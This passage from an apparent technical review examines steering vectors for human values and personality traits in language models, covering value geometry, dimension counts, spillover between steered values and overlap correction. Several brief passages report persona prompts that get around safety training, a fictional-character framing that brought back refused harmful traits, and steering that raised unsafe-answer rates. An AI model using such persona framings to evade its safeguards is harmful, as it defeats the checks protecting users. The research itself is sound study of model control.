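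The shared component in Abootorabi and colleagues' data has more than one possible explanation. People wrote most of the positive answers and a language model wrote the neutral ones, so every vector may partly reflect the difference between human and machine prose. That difference is unlikely to explain the circular order, because the mean-difference vectors still fitted the circle when one model rewrote all the questions and answers. The neutral answers also tend to dispute costs, evidence or side effects, so the shared component might represent arguing from principle rather than from practicalities. Steering towards any of the 20 values would then strengthen it. The fit to the circle does not measure the size of the shared component, because the calculation removes it first.

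Centring also changes what a negative similarity means. Centred vectors add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way. For 20 centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs is always −1/19, or about −0.05. Two values with a negative similarity after centring are less alike than the average pair, but adding one of the original vectors doesn't necessarily weaken the other value.

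### An earlier map with opposites close together

The shared component may help explain a puzzling result from Jin and colleagues. They mapped the similarities between vectors for ten Schwartz values at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each value, they trained a linear classifier to separate examples for it from examples against it, and used the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane as the vector. Values in the same higher-order group, such as conservation, have similar patterns. So do five values that Schwartz's theory associates with self-expansion and growth.

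Yet some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, also point in similar directions. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with the human one. That may be right, but their map shows cosine similarities between uncentred vectors. Security and self-direction could share a large component and still point in opposite directions once it is removed, like v₁ and v₂. Such a component could arise if GPT-4o, which wrote the examples, described people who act on a value as more admirable than people who act against it. Recalculating the similarities with centred vectors would show whether the opposites separate.

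The method adds some uncertainty. About 100 pairs of examples per value were enough to train the classifiers, but the activations have 4,096 dimensions. Many planes with different perpendicular directions can separate so few examples. Two equally accurate classifiers for security could therefore give different similarities to self-direction.

The value vectors relate to the right topics. When Jin and colleagues looked up which tokens the vectors in Llama 3 8B Instruct favour most, achievement gave "perseverance", hedonism "indulge" and power "politician", along with many meaningless fragments. We would also expect this result if the vectors encoded a value's vocabulary more than a preference for that value.

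*PERSONA* (2026), which covers personality traits and not values, finds that the vectors for opposing traits have strongly negative cosine similarities, as one would expect. Whether the vectors for two opposites point in opposing directions probably depends on the contrast used to define each vector as well as on the model.

### Why a match with the circle is not a count

The correlation tests only whether the model's similarities follow the pattern predicted in T. That pattern fits into two dimensions, but values that occupy many dimensions can produce it too, so a good match does not show that the model's values have only two.

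Suppose each value vector has two parts of equal length. One part is the value's position on a shared circle. The other points in a direction unique to that value, perpendicular to the circle and to every other value's unique direction. The similarity between any two different values is then 0.5 × T. These similarities correlate perfectly with the prediction, yet none of the 20 vectors is a linear combination of the others. After centring, the first two principal components would explain 56 per cent of the variance, and the rest would be split equally among 17 more components.

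In such a model, an engineer could change tradition along its private direction without changing the other 19 values, at least at the layer of the intervention. Similarities merely proportional to T do not rule this out. They would have to equal T to confine the values to two dimensions. Conversely, twenty vectors could lie in a plane at angles unrelated to Schwartz's order, and they would not match the circle despite having only two dimensions.

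### Component counts for roles and traits

Researchers have estimated the number of dimensions more directly by applying principal component analysis to large sets of roles and personality traits. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, answering 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. They dropped answers in which the model didn't take on the role and made separate vectors for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model. Gemma 2 27B needed 4 components to explain 70 per cent of the variance, Qwen 3 32B needed 8, and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19.

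Only the first component is nearly the same in all three models. It runs from characters such as a bard or a ghost to roles such as a reviewer or a consultant, and the models' ordinary assistant behaviour lies close to the reviewer and consultant end. The roles' positions on this component correlate above 0.92 for each pair of models. On the second component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but neither correlates with Gemma above 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56.

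Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis separately, as the average activation in ordinary assistant answers minus the average over fully played roles. Its cosine similarity to the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. When the base version of Gemma processed the same role-play texts, its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the instruction-tuned version. So instruction tuning left the main differences between roles mostly intact in Gemma, but it weakened the match with Schwartz's circle in Qwen.

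The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "calm" or "flippant", in place of roles. It took 4 components to account for 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and 7 in Llama, down from 19 for roles in the same Llama model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) read the role results as promising evidence for a low-dimensional "persona space", but limited because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

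Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied more traits but only one model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They took 385 traits from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cunning to honourable or warm to cold. For each end of a scale, they had the model play characters known for that trait in ten everyday scenarios. The trait vector is the difference between the average activations for the two ends.

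The first component explains 37 per cent of the variance and separates traits such as "knowledgeable" from traits such as "ignorant". The second explains 22 per cent and separates warm traits from cold ones. Studies of how people judge each other's personalities have long found the same two dimensions. The correlations between trait vectors also resemble the correlations between the volunteers' ratings (r = 0.77). Geng and colleagues shuffled the trait names 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a resemblance close to this. Centring made almost no difference here, because the average vector was only 7 per cent as long as a typical one. The average is short partly because the choice of which end of a scale comes first is arbitrary, so a direction that many traits share can cancel out.

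Character names contribute to the match, presumably because the model has read about the same characters that the volunteers rated. Among 220 traits that worked with every type of prompt, the correlation was 0.78 when the prompt named both character and trait, and 0.64 when it named only the trait. The correlation without names is still substantial but, as with persona prompts, it reflects what the model has learned about people more than its own dispositions.

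### Why the counts depend on the sample

The trait analysis also shows how much a count depends on the criterion. The first two components stand out, but they cover only 59 per cent of the variance, and reaching 90 per cent takes 21. Geng and colleagues also calculate the participation ratio, which needs no cut-off:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. If four components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 4. For the 385 traits, the ratio is 5.16. The same vectors therefore have two, five or 21 dimensions, depending on how dimensions are counted.

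The choice of traits matters just as much. For example, a researcher might have ten trait vectors of equal length, with four pointing along a direction A, four pointing opposite to A, one pointing along a perpendicular direction B, and one pointing opposite to B. A then explains 80 per cent of the variance and B 20 per cent, so one component is enough to reach 70 per cent. If the researcher removes three of the vectors pointing along A and three of those pointing opposite to it, A and B explain half the variance each, and reaching 70 per cent takes two components even though the model has not changed. Similarly, a list with many near-synonyms for kindness will make kindness a large component, and a list without religious roles is unlikely to produce a component for tradition.

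A model's refusals can also affect which traits are sampled. When Geng and colleagues gave only the name of a trait, the model often declined to act out the harmful end of a scale, and 18 of 54 morally loaded traits dropped out of the analysis. Asking it to play a fictional character with that trait brought all 18 back. Without these prompts, the resulting map would have left out many of the moral conflicts.

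Further training can also change the number of dimensions, even when the personas and the method stay the same. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the participation ratio for a set of personas in a Qwen3 model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. The ratio fell, most clearly in the layers near the output. It would not have changed if all the personas had moved the same distance in the same direction.

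### Why a large component need not steer

Principal components describe how activations differ across a set of texts, whereas the effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to a change in those activations. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, x and y. Across the roles, x varies with a standard deviation of 10 and y with a standard deviation of 1, so x accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. If the logit for the traditional option is 3y, adding to x doesn't affect the choice, but a small addition to y does. For example, x might reflect how poetic a role's language is, which differs greatly between a ghost and an accountant but is irrelevant to whether a company should keep its religious holidays.

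A component therefore needs a causal test, and the Assistant Axis has passed one. When Lu and colleagues steered their three models away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to drop their identity as an AI and present themselves as the character in the prompt. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training. The researchers also tried setting a lower limit on the position along the axis:

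h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the stream's position along it, and τ is the lower limit. The method raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the others unchanged. Applying it at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

Even so, the axis combines identity, safety and style rather than representing a single value. Strong steering away from the assistant end also made Gemma and Llama write mystical, theatrical prose. The axis is the largest component of role space and can be an effective control, but it doesn't correspond to a contested value, so it offers no way to trade tradition against autonomy. If a vector for tradition overlapped with the axis, steering towards tradition would also change how firmly the model keeps to its assistant role.

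Vectors can also steer a model without fitting the circular arrangement of values. The optimised vectors of Abootorabi and colleagues have angles unrelated to the circle, but they shift the target value in Qwen almost as well as the other vectors do. The researchers find that they also affect the other values less predictably.

Even perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, as the earlier calculation with tradition and security showed. Near-perpendicular vectors are normal in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors usually have a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.03. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The largest cosine similarity between any two of them is 0.086, yet steering with them changed behaviour mostly along one dimension,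 how independently the model acted.

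## What else changes when one value is steered

A direct way to test whether values can be controlled separately is to steer one and measure the others too. Dang and colleagues did this with just the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Steering along either axis also moved their models along the other.

### Two cultural axes

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote candidate dilemmas for ten survey items, five per axis. The items on the traditional–secular axis concern God, obedience, abortion, national pride and authority. Those on the survival–self-expression axis concern security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust. The researchers kept 600 dilemmas, split equally among family, workplace and legal settings. They used half to extract the vectors and half to test them. Two human raters and a language model checked the 300 test dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism, and 296 passed by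 majority vote.

The researchers steered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, each at the four layers where a vector changed the answers most. They then turned the probabilities of the two answer letters into a position on the map. To do this, they averaged the probabilities for each survey item, rescaled them to the survey's response range, and combined the ten results with weights from a factor analysis of human data.

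Their measure of spillover is the entanglement ratio:

E = |shift along the other axis| / |shift along the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means only the intended axis moved, and a ratio of 1 means both axes moved equally far. The average was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. As the steering strength varied, the two vectors traced nearly overlapping paths across the map.

These ratios are high. If random vectors shifted the model along both axes independently and by similar amounts, their median ratio would be 1. The vectors for the two axes are only slightly more selective than that.

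However, the two vectors do not seem to be fully interchangeable. If they had the same effect at different strengths, the ratio for one would be the reciprocal of the ratio for the other, such as 0.5 and 2, and the two ratios would average at least 1. The reported averages are lower. If those averages give both vectors equal weight, some separate control remains, but using it would weaken the intended shift. For example, if the ratio were 0.75 in both directions and effects simply added up, subtracting enough of the other vector to cancel the side effect would leave only 44 per cent of the intended shift.

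### Whether models exceed the human coupling

Dang and colleagues suggest that the entanglement reflects a real dependency, because the two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries. A country one standard deviation above average on one axis is, on average, 0.474 standard deviations above average on the other. As a rough yardstick, then, a vector that only reproduced this association would have a ratio of 0.474. The models' ratios are 1.5 to 1.7 times as high, so by this yardstick the axes are more strongly linked in the models than across countries.

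The comparison assumes that countries are equally spread out on both axes. If they were twice as spread out on one axis as on the other, the yardstick would be 0.95 for one vector and 0.24 for the other, averaging 0.59. The average would reach 0.72 only if countries were about 2.7 times as spread out on one axis as on the other. Unequal spread alone is therefore unlikely to explain the excess, provided that the published averages cover both vectors equally.

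Converting answers to map positions is a more serious problem. In a factor analysis, an item usually has some weight on both axes. Suppose each of the five tradition items has a weight of 0.25 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.05 on the other. A vector that raises only these five answers, by one unit each, moves the model by 1.25 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second. The ratio is 0.2, even though no answer about security, trust or tolerance has changed. With negative cross-weights, the conversion would hide spillover instead.

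The items on the two axes also overlap in content. Views on whether homosexuality is justifiable count towards the survival–self-expression axis, and views on whether abortion is justifiable count towards the traditional–secular one. A vector that made the model more permissive about sexual morality in general would move it along both axes, and so would a change in its attitudes to religion. Either change would also move a person along both axes, which is probably part of the reason the axes correlate across countries.

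The correlation also describes differences between countries, not changes within one. A closer human parallel to steering would be how far a society moves on one axis when something shifts it on the other. That movement could be larger or smaller than the correlation implies.

The two axes are probably more strongly coupled in the models than in people on this measure. It is much less certain that the models represent the axes as more closely related than people do, because both vectors come from dilemmas with the same template and the same pair of answer letters. This shared format could make the vectors overlap more. The changes in the ten separate items would be more informative than the two map coordinates.

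### Families, courts and workplaces

The ratio varies a good deal with the setting of the dilemmas. In each table cell, the left number is for the vector alone and the right number is for the vector combined with a prompt.

| Model | All settings | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
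| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.80 |

The prompt describes a citizen of the target country, such as Aarav from India, who considers God very important and might sign a petition. Adding this prompt lowered the overall ratio in all three models, but only Llama's fell substantially, and the standard deviation of Llama's new ratio is 0.19. In workplace dilemmas, the ratio rose slightly in every model. The prompt describes the citizen's position on all ten survey items, so it may itself be pulling both axes towards their targets. A lower ratio therefore doesn't show that the vector has become more selective.

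A combined score can also hide opposite effects. When Dang and colleagues steered Qwen along the survival–self-expression axis at a strength of 0.2, it moved 0.15 towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 towards survival in legal ones. Across all settings, the intended shift was −0.0013. A side effect of 0.1 would be about 77 times as large as that shift, so the ratio of the two is meaningful only where the intended shift is reasonably large.

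The entanglement ratio also ignores direction, so a vector can have a low ratio even if it moves a model the wrong way along the axis it targets. A positive strength should push a model towards self-expression, but Llama moved towards survival by 0.17 to 0.26 in all three settings, unless the paper's analyses use different sign conventions. Similarly, when the researchers combined a prompt and a vector to bring Gemma closer to Denmark's position, it covered 22 to 54 per cent of the distance on the traditional–secular axis, depending on the setting, but moved away from Denmark on the survival–self-expression axis in every setting.

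Used alone, the steering vectors also lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions from a multilingual knowledge test, by 2.4 percentage points in Llama, 2.7 in Qwen and 4.4 in Gemma.

### Twenty values at once

With only two axes, a side effect has just one place to appear. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of 20 Schwartz values in turn and measured the effect on all 20. The model had to choose between an answer that expresses a value and a neutral one. Each entry of their 20 by 20 table is the change in how often the model picks the value-aligned answer:

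T(A, B) = accuracy on value B when steered towards A − accuracy on value B without steering

The 380 entries off the diagonal describe spillover. Some vectors are strong and raise everything, and some values are easy to raise whatever the vector, so the researchers subtracted the row and column averages. The following made-up table shows what this does:

| Steered towards | Change in conformity | Change in stimulation |
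|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +12 | +8 |
| Hedonism | +3 | +7 |

The row averages are 10 and 5, and the column averages and overall average are all 7.5. The adjusted entry for tradition and conformity is 12 − 10 − 7.5 + 7.5 = +2. For tradition and stimulation it is 8 − 10 − 7.5 + 7.5 = −2. The adjusted table correctly shows that the tradition vector raises conformity more than stimulation, but it also makes stimulation look suppressed when it rose by 8 points.

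Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that good vectors raise compatible values and suppress opposing ones. The adjusted entries can show this only in a relative sense, because they add up to zero, so some must be negative. The adjustment also removes the spillover that most damages independent control. If a vector raised all 20 values equally, every adjusted entry in its row would be close to zero.

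To test whether the remaining spillover follows Schwartz's circle, the researchers averaged the adjusted entries at each distance, from neighbouring values (one step) to opposite ones (ten steps). They then scored how consistently the average falls with distance. A score of 1 means it falls at every step, and 0 means it has no consistent relation to distance. On the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the four methods that start from differences in activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83, while the three that look for a vector that changes the model's choices scored between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama 3.1 8B, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the other three scored below zero. With only ten distances, a score has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant on its own, so the consistent gap between the two groups is better evidence than any single score.

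The two groups steer the target about equally well on Qwen, so a method's success on the target is a poor guide to its effects on other values. On Llama, the three strongest activation-based methods might have more orderly side effects only because their effects are larger. The fourth, the gradual path guided by a classifier, is a fairer comparison because it raises the target by 6.6 percentage points, about as much as the behaviour-based methods do. Its side effects still follow the circle to some degree.

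The researchers also asked what best predicts orderly side effects across the 14 combinations of method and model. For this they used a second score, which takes the size of the effects into account:

score = (1/380) · Σ T_adj(A, B) · cos(18° × steps between A and B)

Here T_adj is the adjusted table. This score correlates at 0.84 with how well a method's vectors match the circle and at 0.78 with the gain on the target value. The paper cites this as support for the importance of geometry, but with 14 cases the two correlations are practically indistinguishable. The difference between the correlations is larger, at 0.18, for a score based only on the order of the effects.

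If steering one value changes others in an orderly way, that is good evidence that the values share a structure, but it is also evidence against independent control. If the values lay on a perfect circle, steering towards tradition would leave only the two values at right angles to it unchanged and would move the other 17. A developer could predict these changes and decide whether to accept them, but could not increase tradition alone.

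A vector that moved only tradition would have no side effects to put in order, so it would score about zero on the formula above. The behaviour-based methods also score near zero, which may mean that their side effects are small or that they are large and haphazard. Abootorabi and colleagues describe them as less predictable. For someone who wants separate control, the average size of the unadjusted side effects matters more than this score, and a method with small, haphazard ones might be the better choice.

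Individual entries in the table are imprecise because each value has only about 20 test questions, the held-out tenth of 200 examples. The value labels also overlap, so a question that tests conformity may come from an argument that expresses both conformity and tradition. Some of the transfer between neighbouring values may therefore be success on the target value, counted twice.

### Predicting which values will change

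Predictions could also come from a source other than Schwartz's theory, such as a map of how a model's values influence one another. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated such a map for each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They asked each model yes-or-no questions about 17 attributes, which they call values, while it played each of 100 roles and also with no role. They repeated this with each of 25 sparse autoencoder features amplified a hundredfold, which gave 2,525 sets of scores per model.

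A standard procedure, the Peter–Clark algorithm, then turned these scores into a graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values and removes a link if its two values are statistically independent when certain other values are held constant. The pattern of the remaining links determines the direction of some of them, which become arrows. If an arrow or a chain of arrows leads from value A to value B, steering A should also change B.

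The researchers tested this with 25 new roles and new questions. They compared each model's graph with a reference graph that GPT-4o had drawn using Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often another value changed when the steered value did.

| Model and method | Downstream in the model's graph | Not downstream | Downstream in the reference graph | Not downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
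| Gemma 2B, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The models' own graphs have some predictive power, most clearly for feature steering in Llama. In the second column, which matters more for separate control, values that should have stayed the same changed about half the time. Some of these changes may be trivial, since even a tiny difference in a value's score counts.

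The values that the reference graph marked as downstream changed less often than the others in all four comparisons, so the graph did worse than no graph at all. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human ones. But their 17 attributes include anxiety disorder, resilience and social cynicism, which have no place on Schwartz's circle, so GPT-4o had to build much of the graph without guidance from his theory. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the theory, and it doesn't contradict the partial match with the circle in larger models.

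It is also doubtful that the arrows represent causes. The algorithm assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several values at once, but a role prompt is such a factor. If the role of a nurse raises both empathy and understanding, the algorithm may draw an arrow between them even though neither affects the other. Kang and colleagues attribute many of the unexpected changes to one factor influencing several values in this way. On average, a role prompt changed 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with just over four for a single feature. They see this as a sign that features are more precise, but a feature may also change fewer values because its overall effect is weaker.

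### Personality traits as a test case

Studies of personality steering cover traits rather than contested values, but they add results from a larger model and tests on free text. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, much larger than most models in steering research. They had it answer a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits as each of 406 fictional characters. Then they recorded its activations while it answered ordinary questions in line with each character's self-description, and used linear regression on these activations to find the direction that best predicts each trait score.

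The five directions were nearly perpendicular, but so are most random vectors in a space with this many dimensions. The regression for each trait also had few data points, because the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 totals. The directions do capture some real signal, since directions for the same trait agreed reasonably well when the researchers computed them from different parts of the text, and they separated adjectives that describe opposite ends of a trait.

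A direction that predicts a trait well may not control it. Suppose that extraversion adds (1, 1) to the residual stream, and the topic of conversation adds a varying amount of (0, 1). The first entry alone then predicts extraversion best, which gives the direction (1, 0). But extraversion changes both entries, so adding (1, 0) puts the model in a state that extraversion does not normally produce, and later layers may not respond to it as extraversion.

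In the main steering test, the model picked the five statements that fit it best from five extraverted ones ("I make friends easily") and five introverted ones ("I don't talk a lot"). Increasing the strength of the best vector steadily moved the choices from introverted to extraverted. The same vector had no visible effect at any strength when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and it made little difference to open-ended answers. Frising and Balcells did not report what happened to the other four traits in the forced-choice test, so their evidence for independence comes from the angles, not from steering.

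*PERSONA* reports much stronger control over free text, mostly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This may be partly because its method keeps adding the vector while the model writes, whereas Frising and Balcells add it only at the last token of the prompt. The limited control in the 70-billion-parameter model may therefore be due more to the intervention than to the model's size or the geometry of its traits.

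*PERSONA* also tests directly for spillover. The researchers steered a model towards being outgoing at a constant strength while varying how strongly they steered it towards compassion. One unit of compassion steering raised the agreeableness score by about 5.3 points out of 100 and the extraversion score by 0.6. The side effect was 11 per cent of the intended effect, and the result was similar at five neighbouring layers. This is some of the best evidence that two tendencies in a language model can be steered separately, but it covers only one pair of traits.

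The vectors for nervous and careless are more similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness at a strength of 2 raised the nervous score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the careless score from 2.8 to 18.2. The side effect is 18 per cent of the intended one, far less than the 60 per cent expected if scores simply followed the vectors. However, the careless score became more than six times as high, and we can't tell from a raw 100-point scale whether that is a small change.

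*PERSONA* also claims that side effects are predictable because they add up. At a strength of 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both to the baseline of 2.8 predicts 11.2 for the two vectors together, which is exactly what the researchers measured. But the nervous vector alone gives 10.5, so the inventive vector changes the total very little. A convincing test would combine two vectors that each have a large side effect on the same trait.

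The most closely related vectors would be the hardest test of separate steering. Calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of 0.75, but the unsteered model already scores above 93 on both, so steering toward one has almost no room to raise the other. Steering against calm would avoid this problem. It lowers the calm score from 96.1 to 54.8, and it would be easy to check how far the dependable score falls with it.

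The trait closest to a contested value is openness, which runs from inventive to consistent. The study describes the consistent end as a preference for routine, tradition and proven methods. Steering openness also affected an agreed norm, the refusal of harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to a standard set of such requests 25.3 per cent of the time without steering, 29.8 per cent when steered towards inventiveness and 20.5 per cent when steered towards consistency. Chance could account for a good part of each difference from the baseline, but the two differences were in opposite directions, as one would expect from a real side effect. A developer who steered a model towards or away from tradition in this way could change how safely it behaves, and a test that measured only other personality traits would miss the change.

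## Steering several values at once and correcting their overlap

A developer may want a mix of values, such as a little more weight on tradition and a lot more on security, with obedience left as it is. The simplest method adds one steering vector per value, each multiplied by the requested amount. If the vectors overlap, the resulting mix differs from the one requested. The developer can calculate this overlap and subtract it before steering, at least at the layer where the vectors are added.

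### How overlap distorts a request

Let d₁ to d_K be the steering vectors for K values, each scaled to length 1, and let w₁ to w_K be the requested amounts. The uncorrected method adds

p = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

The dot product of p with d_j measures how far this moves the stream along value j:

d_j · p = Σₖ (d_j · dₖ) wₖ = (Gw)_j

G is the Gram matrix of the vectors, the table of their dot products. Because each vector has length 1, the entries are cosine similarities. Adding the vectors with weights w moves the stream along them by Gw. For example, steering value 1 alone by one unit also moves the stream along value 2 by the cosine between d₁ and d₂.

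To deliver w itself, the developer solves Gα = w for the coefficients α, which gives α = G⁻¹w. This works for any w, as long as none of the vectors is a linear combination of the others.

With two values whose vectors have a cosine of c, a request for the first value alone gives

p = (d₁ − c·d₂) / (1 − c²)

This vector has a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, and its length is 1/√(1 − c²). The vector (0.8, −1.6, 0) from an earlier example, which raised tradition without obedience, is the same correction for c = 0.6 at a different length.

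| Cosine between the vectors | Leak without correction | Corrected coefficients | Length of corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 1.96 and −1.37 | 1.40 |
| 0.92 | 92% | 6.51 and −5.99 | 2.55 |

The second row uses the cosine from the centring example, where two values shared one large component. The correction subtracts nearly all of that component, so the push must be 2.55 times as long to move the stream equally far along the target. If the developer keeps the length at 1 to avoid disturbing the model, the stream moves only 0.39 units along the target. The coefficients of 6.51 and −5.99 also make independent errors in the two vectors almost nine times as large.

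### Four groups of values in climate questions

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on climate questions from the Stack Exchange forums. A language model labelled 1,255 questions with twelve candidate values, which the researchers merged into four groups: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics (later generations and ecology). Each group's vector is the average difference in activations between prompts with a persona holding that value and neutral prompts.

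In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosines between these vectors range from 0.54 for accuracy and social justice to 0.87 for social justice and future ethics. According to the formula and the published cosines, moving the stream towards social justice alone requires adding about 4.7 units of the social justice vector and subtracting about 3.1 units of future ethics and 1.2 of technology and economics.

The researchers steered towards one group at a time on 200 test questions. A DeepSeek model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value. The rate is the share of comparisons in which it chose the steered answer, with ties counting as half, so 50 per cent means no change. The net steering effect is the rate for the target group minus the average rate for the other three.

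| Vectors | Target | Other values | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Contrastive, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| From a classifier, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 |

The correction raised the net effect by 8.1 points, but only 1.6 of these came from more emphasis on the target. The other 6.5 came from less emphasis on the other values, which averaged 7.1 points below 50 per cent with the correction and 0.6 points below without it. The uncorrected vectors were therefore closer to what a developer would want if the other values should stay unchanged, even though the cosines predicted leaks of 54 to 87 per cent. The net effect doesn't show this because it also rises when the other values are suppressed. A vector that left the target at 50 per cent and pushed the other values down to 36 would also score 14.

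Some suppression is probably unavoidable because answers are limited to 256 tokens, so writing more on one subject leaves less room for another. For example, one user asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. When steered towards accuracy without the correction, the model wrote about cost savings and property value. With the correction, it recommended taking photos and measuring the insulation's R-value, and its score for technology and economics fell from 3 to 0 out of 5.

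Results from other judges suggest that the correction may strengthen the target value more than the main result indicates. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the same answers, the correction raised the rate for the target value from 52.3 to 58.4 per cent and lowered the rate for other values from 48.3 to 44.9 per cent. Human annotators judged 240 comparisons and preferred the steered answer on the target value 33 per cent of the time with the correction and 15 per cent without it. On other values, they preferred it 14 per cent of the time with the correction and 12 per cent without it. Ties count against the steered answer in these human judgements, so 50 per cent is not the neutral point.

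The correction may also simply steer more strongly. Pan and colleagues describe the new coefficients as the only change at generation time, which would make the corrected vectors roughly 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected ones. In a test on 20 questions, the corrected vectors did better at every nominal strength. But at a strength of 26, where they would be about as long as the uncorrected vectors at 45, their net effect was 10.4 points, compared with 11.7 for the uncorrected ones. Twenty questions are too few to rank the methods, but a fair comparison would use vectors of equal length.

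The gain from correction is smaller in the larger models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the net effect rose from 2.5 to 7.2 points, almost entirely because the effect on the target value grew. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 1.2 to 4.0 points. The gain was 10 to 12.5 points in tests of 50 questions each, both with 8 to 12 separate climate values in the 3B model and on a new set of medical ethics questions. In the main test, a plain instruction to emphasise the value reached 16.9 points, about the same as the corrected vectors. Combining the instruction with corrected vectors at half strength reached 27.7 points on half of the questions, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

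### Requests for a mix

All these results come from requests for a single value, although the main reason to want such a method is to steer several at once. Pan and colleagues also tested five mixes of two or three groups, with 100 questions per mix. The net effect averaged 1.9 points with the correction and −2.6 points without it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The correction did worse than no correction when the request combined technology and economics with future ethics, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.76. It also lost in a smaller test that combined social justice with future ethics, by 3.5 points to 15.5. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between the requested vectors. But if only two values are involved and both get equal weight, the formula gives

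G⁻¹(½, ½) = (½, ½) / (1 + c)

This push has the same direction and is only smaller, so the damage more likely comes from the values that the request sets to zero. To raise both "technology and economics" and "future ethics" while keeping social justice at zero, the correction subtracts about 2.1 units of the social justice vector, which overlaps strongly with the two values being raised. A developer who can tolerate some movement in social justice would do better to allow it than to risk the damage from cancelling it.

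### Whether directions that detect a value can steer it

Pan and colleagues also derived directions from classifiers. For each group, they trained a classifier to recognise questions that involve the group's values, and used its weights as a vector. These vectors barely overlap, and no two have a cosine above 0.21 in the 3B model. The researchers conclude that such directions detect values but are "causally inert", so developers must steer with the overlapping contrastive vectors and correct for the overlap.

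The paper's own table contradicts the claim that the classifier vectors are inert. In the 3B model, they raised the target to 55.5 per cent and had a net effect of 5.8 points, practically the same as the uncorrected contrastive vectors, so they were no more inert than those. The claim fits Llama 3.1 8B better, where the classifier vectors had a net effect of 0.1 points, but the uncorrected contrastive vectors had a net effect of only 1.2 points in that model.

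The comparison also casts doubt on overlap as the main cause of spillover. The contrastive vectors have cosines of up to 0.87 with one another, while the classifier vectors are nearly perpendicular, yet both sets left the other values at just under 50 per cent. If overlap had a large effect, the two results should have differed.

Evidence from steering traits other than values is mixed. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) trained a classifier to detect a persona in the activations, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until classifiers could barely detect the persona. They then scaled the activations along all the removed directions. In Llama 3 8B, scaling them down significantly weakened five of six personas, such as one that writes with emoji. But the prompt had already set up each persona,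 so the experiment doesn't show that such directions can introduce a tendency. *The Steerable Self* compared methods for steering personality in small Llama models. Adding activation vectors was the most consistent way to both strengthen and weaken traits, and classifier directions were less reliable.

### Isolating one workplace value at a time

Researchers can also try to extract vectors that overlap less, instead of correcting the overlap afterwards. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VIAS* for 21 workplace values, including innovation, confidentiality and integrity. Many of these are closer to agreed norms than to contested values, but they can still conflict, as when an innovative idea would require sharing confidential data.

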